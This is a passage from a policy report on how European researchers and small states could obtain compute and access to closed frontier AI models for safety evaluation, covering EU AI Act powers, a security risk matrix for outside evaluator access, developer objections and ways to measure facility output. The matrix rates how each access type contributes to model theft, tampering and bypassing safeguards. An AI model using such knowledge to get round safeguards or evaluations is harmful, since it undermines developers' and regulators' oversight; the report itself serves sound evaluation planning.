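Even a full evaluation would leave some decisions to the developer. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies still largely decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible. Outside evaluators could also use it to see which tests a company had chosen not to run.

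The EU's code of practice offers a third route to access, through external evaluation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, promising independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to model internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code also provides for free access for outside evaluators after release, published criteria for judging applicants, and protection from retaliation for evaluators who act in good faith. This is probably the best opening for a university group, which can apply in its own name. The company still chooses among applicants and makes the first judgement about what level of access is appropriate.

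Developers' own programmes are easier to enter but narrower. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks the identity of security researchers and gives them models with looser safeguards, but the programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. RUSI notes that some researchers in such programmes do not know exactly what kind of access they have received. Companies have also given academics free credits for their paid services, but these provide the same black-box access that any customer has.

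The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, provides shared methods more than access to models. Its first joint exercise examined how closely results agreed when institutes in different countries ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. This is valuable preparation for testing closed models, but an institute's membership does not oblige any developer to give it access.

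| Route | What it usually gives | Who decides | Use to a state without its own institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a national institute | Tests before release, mostly black-box | Developer | Only through a partner's institute |
| Article 92 | Access by API, possibly source code, mostly after release | Commission | It can ask the Commission to act |
| External evaluation under the code | Black-box in practice, deeper where "appropriate" | Developer, within its promises | Its universities and companies can apply |
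| Developers' programmes | Black-box, sometimes with looser safeguards | Developer | Its researchers can apply |
| Joint testing by the network | Common tests, on an open-weight model in the first exercise | Member institutes | An EU state takes part through the AI Office |

### Options for a state without an institute

Few European states have an institute. France set up INESIA in early 2025, and Spain has a supervisory agency, AESIA. An EU member without either can still request the use of the strongest legal powers. Article 88 of the Act lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products under the Act, ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models when the authority needs this for its own work. Member states can also ask the panel of independent scientists to help with enforcement.

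A state needs a working authority before it can send such a request. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would serve as a state's single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had done so. Naming an office would cost the others almost nothing compared with buying machine time.

Norway, which is outside the EU, is trying a partnership with the UK. In November the two countries signed a statement of intent on computing, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The partnership could let Norwegian specialists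 work alongside the British institute's staff and learn its methods. It would not automatically let them use a developer's unreleased model, because the developer agreed to give the institute access and could object to anyone else using it.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, much as EMBL stations staff in Hamburg and Grenoble. If member states could second people to these teams, a small country could have someone inside a leading company for the cost of one salary. However, the AI Act does not clearly oblige the companies to accept the teams.

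### Connecting to a model or hosting it

A shared facility that wants closed models for its users can connect to the developer's servers or ask the developer to place the model on the facility's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the security that either option would require. It draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and government, and on three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. The paper does not cover access by regulators, so its advice fits a research facility better than it fits the AI Office.

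They rate how much each type of access contributes to each kind of security failure. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
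| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Access to the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of their example incidents did not involve evaluators, so the matrix is a better guide to where failures could happen than to how often they do. It is still useful for planning. Permission to change a model is the riskiest kind of access overall, and permission only to query it is among the safest.

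Connecting is therefore the easier design. The facility needs locked-down workstations, accounts with hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically when the test ends. For deeper access, Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export" environments, in which evaluators can work with a model's parameters but cannot copy them out. The developer would run that environment, and the facility would mainly supply trustworthy people.

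Hurel and colleagues assume that the model stays with its owner, so they assign every technical control, such as protected hardware for the parameters and sealed spaces for fine-tuning, to the developer. If the parameters moved to a public machine, the public operator would have to provide these controls. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed five security levels for protecting model parameters, from defence against amateurs at level one to defence against the most capable states' top-priority operations at level five. A developer is unlikely to send its parameters to a site with a lower level than its own.

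Europe's academic supercomputers would not qualify to host a closed model as they stand. They serve thousands of users from many institutions, and an intruder could get in through any user's account. In May 2020 intruders used stolen login details to get into several of them, and centres including Jülich and Edinburgh suspended user access while they investigated. A hosted model would need its own isolated machine. On the earlier cost assumptions, 64 GPUs with two staff cost about €860,000 a year. Four security specialists at €90,000 each would bring that to roughly €1.2 million, excluding the cost of any special building. The developer's software might also not run on the facility's chips, since some developers, such as Google, design their own chips for their models.

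An arrangement at the ESRF in Grenoble might avoid some of these problems. Outside institutes own and run some of its beamlines (the stations where scientists use the X-rays) and give the ESRF's general users about a third of the time. A developer could similarly install its own sealed racks in a public centre, keep control of the model's parameters and reserve a share of the time for outside evaluators. The centre would provide the hall, power and vetted users. No developer has offered this, and most would probably see little reason to, since evaluators can connect remotely.

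Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the people who get access and assessing an evaluator's own security before the test begins. A facility open to researchers from dozens of countries cannot screen everyone, but it could follow the example of ESO, whose staff carry out many observations for astronomers who never travel to Chile. A university group could write a test, and a small vetted team could run it on the closed model and send back the results. This works well for a fixed set of questions but badly for exploratory work, in which the researcher needs to see one answer before thinking of the next question.

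The developer will want every session logged so it can spot anyone extracting the model piece by piece. Evaluators have reason to resist because the logs would contain their private test questions, which lose their value if they end up in a later model's training data. A sensible compromise is for the facility to keep the full logs, give the developer usage statistics, and open individual sessions to the developer when there is a specific suspicion. The contract should also forbid the developer from training on the logged material.

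Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators who find a dangerous capability tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that both sides agree in advance how to disclose it. Evaluators also need a firm limit on how long the developer can delay publication. If the developer can delay until a fault is repaired, it can suppress the finding by leaving the fault unrepaired. A fixed period, after which the evaluators may publish everything except instructions for causing harm, would protect both sides.

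**Liability.** Hurel and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, which would cover a researcher who breaks a term of use by accident. Theft is harder to cover, because a frontier model could be worth billions, more than any university could insure. The usual European legal forms would not reassure the developer either. Members of an ERIC, for example, are normally liable only up to what they have contributed. This protects a small state's budget but leaves the developer with nearly all of the loss, which is another reason to keep the parameters with the developer.

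### Why developers refuse, and the replies

Theft is the objection to outside access with the clearest precedent. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its full parameters were soon available to anyone on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had let those researchers download the model, whereas someone who only sends questions through an API cannot copy the parameters, although a patient attacker could use the answers to train an imitation. The leak is therefore a good reason not to hand out copies, but a weak reason to refuse black-box tests by a few identified people.

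Developers also fear misuse, which is reasonable in the case of Mythos because its skill at finding flaws would help an attacker. Anthropic nevertheless gave it to more than 50 organisations. One more agency, with a defensive job and a small team, would have added little risk as long as it could keep its accounts secure. When Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect the access it was seeking, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. A facility that could show a finished security plan would have a stronger case.

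A facility can do less about export law than about the other objections. Under the June order, even the best-protected laboratory in Europe would have lost access at the same time as a student with a paid account. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation. Governments could try to negotiate an exemption for named evaluators before the next order. The exemption's terms would matter to small states, because the US chip rule of January 2025 did not exempt every EU member. An exemption for an EU body would cover staff from every member state.

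Cost is a weaker objection for simple tests. The 700 GPU hours in the earlier evaluation example would cost €1,400 at €2 an hour. Engineers' time costs more, particularly when outsiders want to see internals that the company's software does not normally expose. A public facility could pay for both the compute and the engineers' time. A developer that dealt with one facility would also need to negotiate only one contract and one security review, instead of separate ones for each country.

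RUSI also mentions that companies hesitate to open models to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and what its staff find could lead to a fine. The UK institute cannot fine anyone, which may be part of its appeal. This is a reason to keep a research facility separate from the AI Office, with clear rules about what it must report. The risk of separation is that the facility might keep a serious danger from the regulator to stay on good terms with a developer, and so fail at the job that justified its funding.

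GovAI's data give limited support to the worry, which some European officials may have, that insisting on access will drive companies away. Of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it examined to regulation, mostly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. Its data end before the Commission could enforce Article 92, so they cannot show how companies will react to a compulsory evaluation.

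### Whether pooling strengthens small states

Joint ownership gives CERN's small members influence, and joint buying helps EuroHPC's members because manufacturers want to sell them supercomputers. Neither advantage was available for Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic owned the model and was not offering it for general sale. Being a larger buyer therefore gave no bargaining power, and the EU, with about 450 million people, waited five months longer for access than the UK did.

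Pooling does give small countries legal leverage. None could credibly threaten Anthropic or OpenAI with a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but each EU member has a part in a body that can. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the power to impose such fines took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the power secured access. Anthropic had promised the access in June and the US order had delayed it, and OpenAI had offered its model in May, before the Commission could compel anyone.

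The British case suggests that states should pool expertise. Ten small countries that each paid for three specialists would have a team of 30, close to the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit in July. At €90,000 a person, each country would pay €270,000 a year. Good evaluators can earn far more in industry, so the team would need freedom to set its own salaries. CERN has this freedom as a treaty organisation, but the AI Office does not. Even at double the salary, each country would pay €2.7 million over five years, a little more than a quarter of the €10 million in the earlier Gigafactory example.

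Such a team would also need something that developers want. ESO gives observing nights to groups that build its instruments, and a developer may similarly give model access to teams that bring a test it lacks. A Baltic team could offer attacks and safeguard tests in Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, for example, because safeguards trained mainly in English may work less well in smaller languages. This specialisation costs little, and a large institute is unlikely to have done it already.

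Treaty membership looks less promising for now. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland and Norway led the initiative (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In November, the signatories of the Paris Declaration spoke of a "common responsibility" for safe AI (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*), but as a diplomatic statement it does not oblige companies to give access to their models. The US government, which has jurisdiction over most of the companies concerned, opposes international regulation. A treaty may also take too long. CERN's founders needed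 about five years to bring theirs into force, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months.

Joint purchasing could still give states some leverage over models that are on sale. If any of the ready-made services that EuroHPC plans to buy from the Gigafactories are closed models, EuroHPC could make the right to test them a condition of purchase, with minimum terms for testing time, depth of access and freedom to publish. A developer that wanted the contract would have a commercial reason to agree. Researchers in every participating state could benefit from the clause, whether or not their government had an institute. The clause would have to wait for later contracts, because bidding for the large sites has closed.

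## Measuring who uses a shared facility and what it produces

Governments that pay for a shared facility eventually ask who used it and what science came of it. Facilities can report use in detail because they log every hour they allocate. Finding out what users would have achieved without the facility is much harder, and few people have tried.

### Counts of projects and hours

EuroHPC awarded 145,161,896 node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and October 2025, according to Wood. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026) gives the same totals in January 2026, so EuroHPC evidently doesn't update them often.

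The earlier *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (Guerreiro, 2024) gives a more informative breakdown, listing the larger awards up to November 2024.

| Access mode | Projects | Node hours | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale | 75 | 63 million | 840,000 |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 138,000 |
| AI and data-intensive applications | 25 | 1 million | 40,000 |

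About a quarter of these projects received 70 per cent of the hours, so the number of projects is a poor measure of who got the computing power. The table also leaves out the small grants for testing and developing code, which probably make up most of the 2,334 projects in the later total.

Node hours are also a poor unit because many nodes have no GPUs. Wood counts 15,597 nodes without GPUs in EuroHPC's machines and 7,869 with them. PRACE weighted its hours by each machine's Linpack speed before comparing countries, but Linpack is a bad guide to AI performance. A safety programme would do better to report GPU hours for each type of chip.

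The AI mode accounted for about 1 per cent of the hours in Guerreiro's table. AI projects could also apply through the other modes, and EuroHPC has since opened its AI Factories, so AI's share is probably higher now. Nobody could work out the share for safety research, because Guerreiro sorts projects into five broad research domains. A study of hidden triggers in language models would be counted in the one that combines engineering, mathematics and computer science.

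Success rates depend heavily on how much computing time a facility has to give. PRACE's first call drew 68 applications and funded ten, with leaders from five countries, as EUbusiness reported. Its 21st call, about ten years later, funded 51 of 63 proposals, with leaders from 16 countries, according to Scientific Computing World's *PRACE awards 2.45 billion core hours for research proposals*. The success rate had risen from 15 to 81 per cent, but PRACE was by then offering more than seven times as many core hours and had raised the minimum project size, which deterred some applicants. Requests averaged twice the available time over the life of the programme and reached five times the available time when the first set of host commitments was running out, according to PRACE (2023).

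PRACE also had hours left over in some later calls, because it had added machines with new types of chip and not all researchers had software ready for them. A new GPU centre could look undersubscribed in its first years for the same reason, even if its researchers badly need GPUs, so cutting its budget on that evidence would be a mistake.

### Which countries win the time

People in smaller and poorer member states sometimes worry that they pay into shared facilities that larger states use. Guerreiro's slides give the number of EuroHPC projects that applicants from each country proposed and won, which allows a rough test of this concern. Applicants won 289 of the 427 projects they proposed, or 68 per cent. The true success rate may be a little higher, since some proposals may still have been under review.

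Payments into the EU budget depend largely on national income, so a country's share of EU GDP is a fair approximation of its share of the EU's funding for the machines. The table uses rounded population and GDP figures for 2024, and its last row combines the eleven central and eastern European states that have joined the EU since 2004.

| Country of the lead researcher | Proposed | Won | Won per million people | Share of EU members' wins | Share of EU GDP |
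|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42 | 28 | 0.3 | 11% | 24% |
| France | 35 | 23 | 0.3 | 9% | 16% |
| Italy | 92 | 73 | 1.2 | 29% | 12% |
| Spain | 46 | 31 | 0.6 | 12% | 9% |
| Sweden | 38 | 24 | 2.3 | 9% | 3% |
| Denmark | 13 | 12 | 2.0 | 5% | 2% |
| Portugal | 19 | 13 | 1.2 | 5% | 2% |
| Cyprus | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Eleven central and eastern members | 26 | 10 | 0.1 | 4% | 13% |

As a group, the twelve EU members with fewer than six million people won 31 projects, or 0.8 per million people, compared with 0.6 per million for the four largest members. But Denmark and Cyprus account for more than half of the 31, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia won none. Germany and France won a much smaller share of the projects than their share of the cost. Both have large national machines, so their researchers had less need to apply.

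The worry is justified for central and eastern Europe. Per head, researchers in the other sixteen members won about seven times as many projects as those in the region's eleven. They applied nearly four times as often, and 70 per cent of their proposals succeeded, compared with 38 per cent from the eleven. With the others' success rate, the eleven would have won 18 projects instead of ten. If they had applied as often as the others and kept their own success rate, they would have won 39. Their low application rate therefore reduced their total more than the panels' decisions did.

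Familiarity with the machines probably explains more of the difference between countries than their shares of LUMI do. Poland, Czechia and Estonia help to pay for LUMI and give out their own shares of it, which the slides do not cover, but Sweden, Denmark and Belgium also have shares and their researchers still did well in the EU's pool. Italy, which won the most projects, hosts Leonardo at the computing centre Cineca, where Italian scientists have run their programs for decades. Cineca's *User Statistics* counts 9,011 active users in 2025, about a third of them international. That count doesn't show who uses the EU's share, because the centre also gives out time through Italian schemes, as Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* explains.

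A country's total also depends on how projects are credited. In her slides, Guerreiro assigns each project to the lead researcher's country. PRACE gave 30 per cent of a project to that country and divided the other 70 per cent equally among all the participating centres. If a German led a project with partners in Spain, the UK and the US, PRACE credited Germany with 47.5 per cent and each of the others with 17.5 per cent. Guerreiro would credit Germany with the whole project. Groups in small states often take part as partners, so her figures may understate how much those groups benefit. Her figures also count projects, not hours.

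PRACE reports that 62 per cent of its computing time went to projects led from a different country than the machine's, and concludes that nationality did not affect an applicant's chances. The figure can't support that conclusion, because a German project on an Italian machine counts as foreign even though both countries were hosts. If researchers from five equal host countries had won all the computing time and used the machines at random, 80 per cent of it would have gone to foreign projects and none to states without a machine. To test for bias, PRACE would have to compare success rates for proposals of similar quality from different countries.

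For a safety programme, the low number of applications is the more useful finding, because a national quota can't help a country whose researchers don't apply. The Competence Centres and Antennas can help those researchers apply, and the EU could judge them partly on how many proposals from their countries reach EuroHPC and how many succeed.

### Papers from telescopes, synchrotrons and computers

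Scientific papers are the usual measure of what a facility produces. Astronomers publish more than a thousand refereed papers a year with data from ESO's telescopes. ESO's librarians link each paper to the observing programme that supplied the data, so ESO can see which programmes led to no paper. Studies in 2015 and 2016 found that 30 to 50 per cent of programmes had produced no paper.

ESO then surveyed the lead astronomers of 1,278 programmes from 2006 to 2013 to find out why they had not published, and received 965 valid replies. Some astronomers were still working on their data years later, some lacked the time or staff to finish, and others had negative or inconclusive results. A facility that counts only papers treats all these cases as the same failure, although a negative result may answer the question the observation was meant to test.

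Paper counts do not allow comparisons between facilities. EGI, a European network of computing centres that grew out of the LHC grid, had more than 116,000 users in 2024 and enabled 2,839 open-access articles, or one for every 41 users, according to EGI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). ESO would have far more articles per user, but mainly because small teams use its telescopes and each write up their own observations. Large physics experiments can have thousands of authors on a single paper. When the two biggest LHC collaborations combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass in 2015, their paper listed 5,154 authors.

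EuroHPC has been slower than ESO to track papers. According to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation, the joint undertaking still had to assess the publications from its research projects, and its website should make project data easier to retrieve and analyse. The evaluation also quotes a supporting study that calls EuroHPC's impact "immense", largely because of how its machines rank. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) cites JUPITER's fourth place in the TOP500 as evidence that the spending was highly effective. A ranking shows that EuroHPC bought a fast machine, which any buyer with the same budget could have done, but it doesn't measure what researchers did with the machine.

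Prizes are better evidence, though only about the best projects. EuroHPC JU points to a simulation of the whole Earth system, run on JUPITER at a resolution of about one kilometre, that won the Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. Its *Publications* page also lists proceedings from its user days, but these collect only some users' papers, so they don't show how many papers users have produced.

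Paper counts are a worse measure of output for safety evaluations than for astronomy. A team that tests an unreleased model may deliver its main findings in a confidential report to the developer, and a programme that rewarded papers would push the team towards other work.

### The economic return on the Large Hadron Collider

The best-known attempt to value a shared European facility is a 2016 cost-benefit analysis of the LHC by the economist Massimo Florio, with Stefano Forte and Emanuela Sirtori. They counted costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025, discounted future amounts at 3 per cent a year, and ran thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. They estimated benefits of about €16.4 billion, costs of €13.5 billion, and a roughly 90 per cent chance that benefits exceeded costs.

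| Benefit | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and young researchers | €5.5 billion | Time at the LHC raises a person's pay for the rest of their career |
| Gains to suppliers and to users of CERN's software | €5.3 billion | High-technology orders bring a firm extra sales and savings worth several times the order |
| Value to people who will never use the LHC | €3.2 billion | Taxpayers would pay what about a thousand students in four countries said they would |
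| Visits, websites and media | €2.1 billion | The public's time and travel show what the experience is worth |
| Scientific papers | €0.3 billion | A paper is worth what it costs to produce |

Of the LHC's estimated benefits, €3.2 billion was estimated from the student survey, which is more than the net benefit of €2.9 billion. So if taxpayers care less about particle physics than students do, the LHC could have cost slightly more than it returned. However, the analysis leaves out the value of future uses of the discoveries, because nobody can predict them. Most of the calculated return comes from training people and buying equipment, and hardly any from the science.

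Equipment purchases for public AI compute would probably bring less economic benefit than those for the LHC. A 2018 study by Paolo Castelnovo, Florio and others followed more than 350 CERN suppliers through their company accounts. After their first CERN order, high-technology suppliers tended to do more research and become more productive, but firms that sold standard products showed no clear gain. CERN often asks its suppliers for parts that nobody has made before, and they learn by making them. GPUs are standard products, and most of their price goes to an American company that has already designed them.

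PRACE's courses reached nearly 23,000 people between 2008 and 2021. In the Commission's evaluation of the Digital Europe programme, individuals valued similar advanced digital courses at €656 to €1,015 each. If PRACE's courses were worth the same, their total value would be €15–23 million, a small fraction of the €400 million of computing time that PRACE's hosts promised for the first five years. This estimate covers only what students would pay, not the gains to their employers, but it suggests that courses alone could not justify buying a supercomputer.

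The assumption about CERN students' pay also has a weakness, because CERN chooses able students who would probably have earned more than average wherever they had trained. Most evidence on shared facilities has the same weakness.

### What the machine time itself changes

Suppose 100 groups apply for machine time and 50 can have it. Half of the applicants are strong groups that publish four papers a year without the machine, and the others publish two. Any group that gets machine time publishes an extra half a paper a year. The panel is fairly good at spotting quality, so it picks 40 strong groups and ten others.

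The winners then publish an average of 4.1 papers and the losers 2.4. Because of selection bias, a facility that compared the two would claim that its machine adds 1.7 papers per group, more than three times the true effect. Counting only the winners' papers overstates the effect even more, because it attributes all 4.1 to the machine.

Comparing groups just above the cut-off with groups just below it can reduce the bias. ESO's grading of middling proposals is nearly random, which is a nuisance for applicants but useful for evaluation, because luck largely decided which of these groups won. If half the groups on each side of the cut-off are strong, those just above it publish 3.5 papers on average and those just below it publish 3, and the difference of 0.5 papers is the true effect.

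No published study of this kind seems to exist for supercomputers, telescopes or AI compute, and the available studies use weaker comparisons. In 2015 Gregor von Laszewski and colleagues examined papers by users of XSEDE, then the main network of academic supercomputers in the United States, and of a national centre for atmospheric research. These papers received significantly more citations than papers by non-users in the same journal issues. But XSEDE's reviewers had picked the better proposals, so the machines may have contributed little to the difference.

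Another 2015 study, by Amy Apon and colleagues, found that American universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but found no such gain in computer science. The gain in history is a reason for caution about the other results, because historians rarely use supercomputers. Universities that can afford one probably differ in other ways that help all their departments.

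Studies of other kinds of support have used better designs. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists just above and below the funding line at the US National Institutes of Health and found that a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra paper over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. The effect may be small partly because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Groups that lose in EuroHPC's calls can also turn to national machines or rent GPUs, so an award may have less effect than its users believe. The effect should be larger for groups that have no alternative, as in many small states.

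Christian Helmers and Henry Overman studied the Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron that cost about £380 million. The government built it in Oxfordshire after also considering a site near Manchester. Helmers and Overman compared the two areas and found that related research clustered close to the new machine. This is fairly strong evidence that a host region benefits. A state that pays for a machine in another country may therefore miss part of the return, even if its researchers receive their full share of machine time. The effect may be weaker for supercomputers, whose users work remotely, but the engineers who run them still live nearby.

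Because there weren't enough computing hours, PRACE's panels rejected many proposals that had passed the scientific threshold. Researchers could use PRACE's archives to compare what the rejected groups published with the output of groups that narrowly won time. They would have to allow for other funding, since 73 per cent of PRACE's users said that other grants also supported their projects. A similar comparison is possible with EuroHPC's AI calls, which award time in order of arrival. Groups that passed the review but applied too late to get time may be as good as the winners, although the earliest applicants are probably better organised.

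### Results from the US pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot opened in January 2024. It awarded time to its first 35 projects in May 2024 and had supported several hundred by late 2025, along with thousands of students who used it in classes. The National Science Foundation leads the pilot, which combines government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including access to models. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, so a safety group could in principle get both GPUs and access to a closed model through the same programme.

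These figures show demand and reach. If 500 projects had shared the roughly 5,000 H100s that Nagar and Eaves estimate, they would have had an average of about ten GPUs each, too few to hold a trillion-parameter model. The programme's public results are mostly counts of projects, students and states, and there seems to be no published comparison of accepted and rejected applicants.

The pilot gives some projects time on public machines and others credits with a commercial cloud company. European governments also have to choose between these options. Comparing similar projects from the two groups could show whether the option that looked cheaper produced as much research, and how many research teams kept buying from the same company after their credits ran out. That would test Davies and Vipra's concern about vouchers.

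### Five indicators for a safety compute programme

A safety programme can avoid some of these problems if it decides what to record before it awards any time.

| Indicator | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work that started in time | Share of projects that ran their first job before the date that mattered, such as the end of a 20-day test period | Groups may stop proposing urgent work if they expect to be late |
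| Published results, including negative ones | Share of projects with a public result within 18 months, and the number of attempts behind each test | Groups may publish trivial results to meet the deadline |
| Evaluations that changed a release decision | Cases in which a developer delayed, restricted or modified a model, as a share of all evaluations delivered before release | Evaluators may exaggerate, and developers may not admit the influence |
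| Reuse by others | Tests that another group ran, and findings that a second group reproduced | Easy tests spread faster than important ones |
| New users | First-time applicants and the countries of all partners, among both applications and awards | Groups may add partners in name only |

If safety projects failed to publish as often as ESO's programmes, nine to fifteen of every thirty grants would produce no paper. Some of those projects would have useful negative results. If one team never sees a harmful behaviour in 30,000 attempts to provoke it, another team can use that finding only if the first publishes the number of attempts and how it made them. A programme could require a two-page public note from every project and count all notes equally, whether or not the project found a fault.

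The release indicator matters most and is the hardest to get right. With Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic had decided against a general release before the UK institute published its findings, so it would be wrong to count that as a decision the institute changed. To avoid such errors, before testing begins, the developer and the evaluators could write down what the developer plans to do and which results would change the plan, then later compare the plan with what happened.

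A year without changed decisions could mean that the models were safe, that the evaluators got access too late, or that the developer ignored their findings. The programme should also record when each report arrived and how the developer responded. It should give full credit for evaluations that find nothing wrong, or evaluators will have a reason to raise false alarms.

The programme should collect the same information from groups that narrowly missed an award, for example with a short questionnaire a year later. If it has many proposals of similar quality around the cut-off, it could draw lots among them. That would make the winners and losers directly comparable without lowering the quality of the selected proposals.

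Thirty grants a year is too few to measure an effect on paper counts. If groups' output typically varies by about two papers a year, it would take around 250 winning groups and 250 near misses to reliably detect a difference of half a paper a year. Far fewer groups are needed to measure whether the proposed study happened at all. If 90 per cent of winners completed their study and only half of the near misses found another way to do theirs, about twenty groups of each kind would be enough to show the difference. A programme of that size could collect them in two or three years.

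## Comparing arrangements for a university group and a small state

Researchers, think tanks and the European Commission have proposed at least seven plans that could change the resources available to safety researchers in Europe, but they disagree about what governments should pay for. Three of the plans would create a laboratory to build frontier models. The others would give outside researchers computing time, pay for their use of companies' existing models, or send inspectors into the companies.

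### Laboratories that would build frontier models

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published a detailed design the same year. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed one research centre and between one and five computing campuses holding 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 units, each with two B200 chips. If a B200 counts as 3.2 H100s, as it does in the Gigafactory tender, that is about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has today.

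| Item | Cost over three years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | €65,000 per GB200 unit |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Networking | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | Chips busy 80 per cent of the time |
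| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

CFG allows €30–35 billion for its laboratory. That is at the low end for such projects, for which *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) found estimates of €35–120 billion over three to seven years. It is also close to the €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise for all seven Gigafactories, but CFG's laboratory would use all of its machines for its own research.

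*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory run as an EU joint undertaking, like EuroHPC, with a board of member states having the final say. The first members would be EU and neighbouring countries plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. In-house teams would do the sensitive work. Programme directors would fund teams in universities and companies to do the rest, so an outside group could get money and machine time from the same person.

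The main worry is that a public laboratory would always be catching up, because companies would keep buying chips while governments negotiated. Juijn and colleagues agree that it should not try to beat American companies at what they already do. Under their plan, it would run three to ten research programmes in areas that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. If the effort failed, governments could recover most of the infrastructure cost by renting out the chips. The research plan is sensible, since a laboratory with the second-best model can still discover something new about safety. The rental plan is weaker because chips become outdated so fast. NVIDIA's newest chips are already more than twice as fast as the B200s that CFG wanted to buy, according to the Gigafactory tender's scores.

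In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a much wider project in which companies and countries would merge their frontier AI work into one civilian effort. They would first build data centres secure enough to resist attacks by the most capable states, then pool their safety research, then scale AI up together, and finally distribute the benefits. Scientists around the world could study the internals of the strongest models through special interfaces or by visiting in person. Brundage notes that interpretability researchers now have to choose between studying open-weight models that trail the frontier and taking a job inside a company.

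Brundage offers no budget, and he admits that trust between countries such as the United States and China is very low or absent. He thinks companies might still join if the alternative were strict regulation or nationalisation, and that governments would want a say in the project and a share of its benefits. The US order of June 2026, which cut off even allied countries from Anthropic's strongest models, counts against his view. His sequence of steps is still useful for planning smaller projects, because no developer will put a closed model on a public machine until security is in place.

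*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized AI countries, which it calls bridge powers, develop frontier models together without the United States and China. A few core sites would do most of the work, and members would contribute money, machines, data or staff. Members could receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions, while other countries could join as research partners on looser terms. The blueprint projects what the leaders will spend but does not set a budget for the joint effort.

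| Year | Largest training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries should pay for this even though they can download strong open-weight models, because licences restrict some uses, security agencies may stop future releases, and countries that always follow will pay more each year to keep up. The US order against foreign users of Claude supports their general point about dependence. But their prediction about open-weight models has not come true so far. In the year after they wrote, Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral all released models with around a trillion parameters or more.

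The blueprint's case also depends on having five Gigafactories by 2027, but the first is unlikely to open before mid-2028. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return. The partnership would also run on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in a note.

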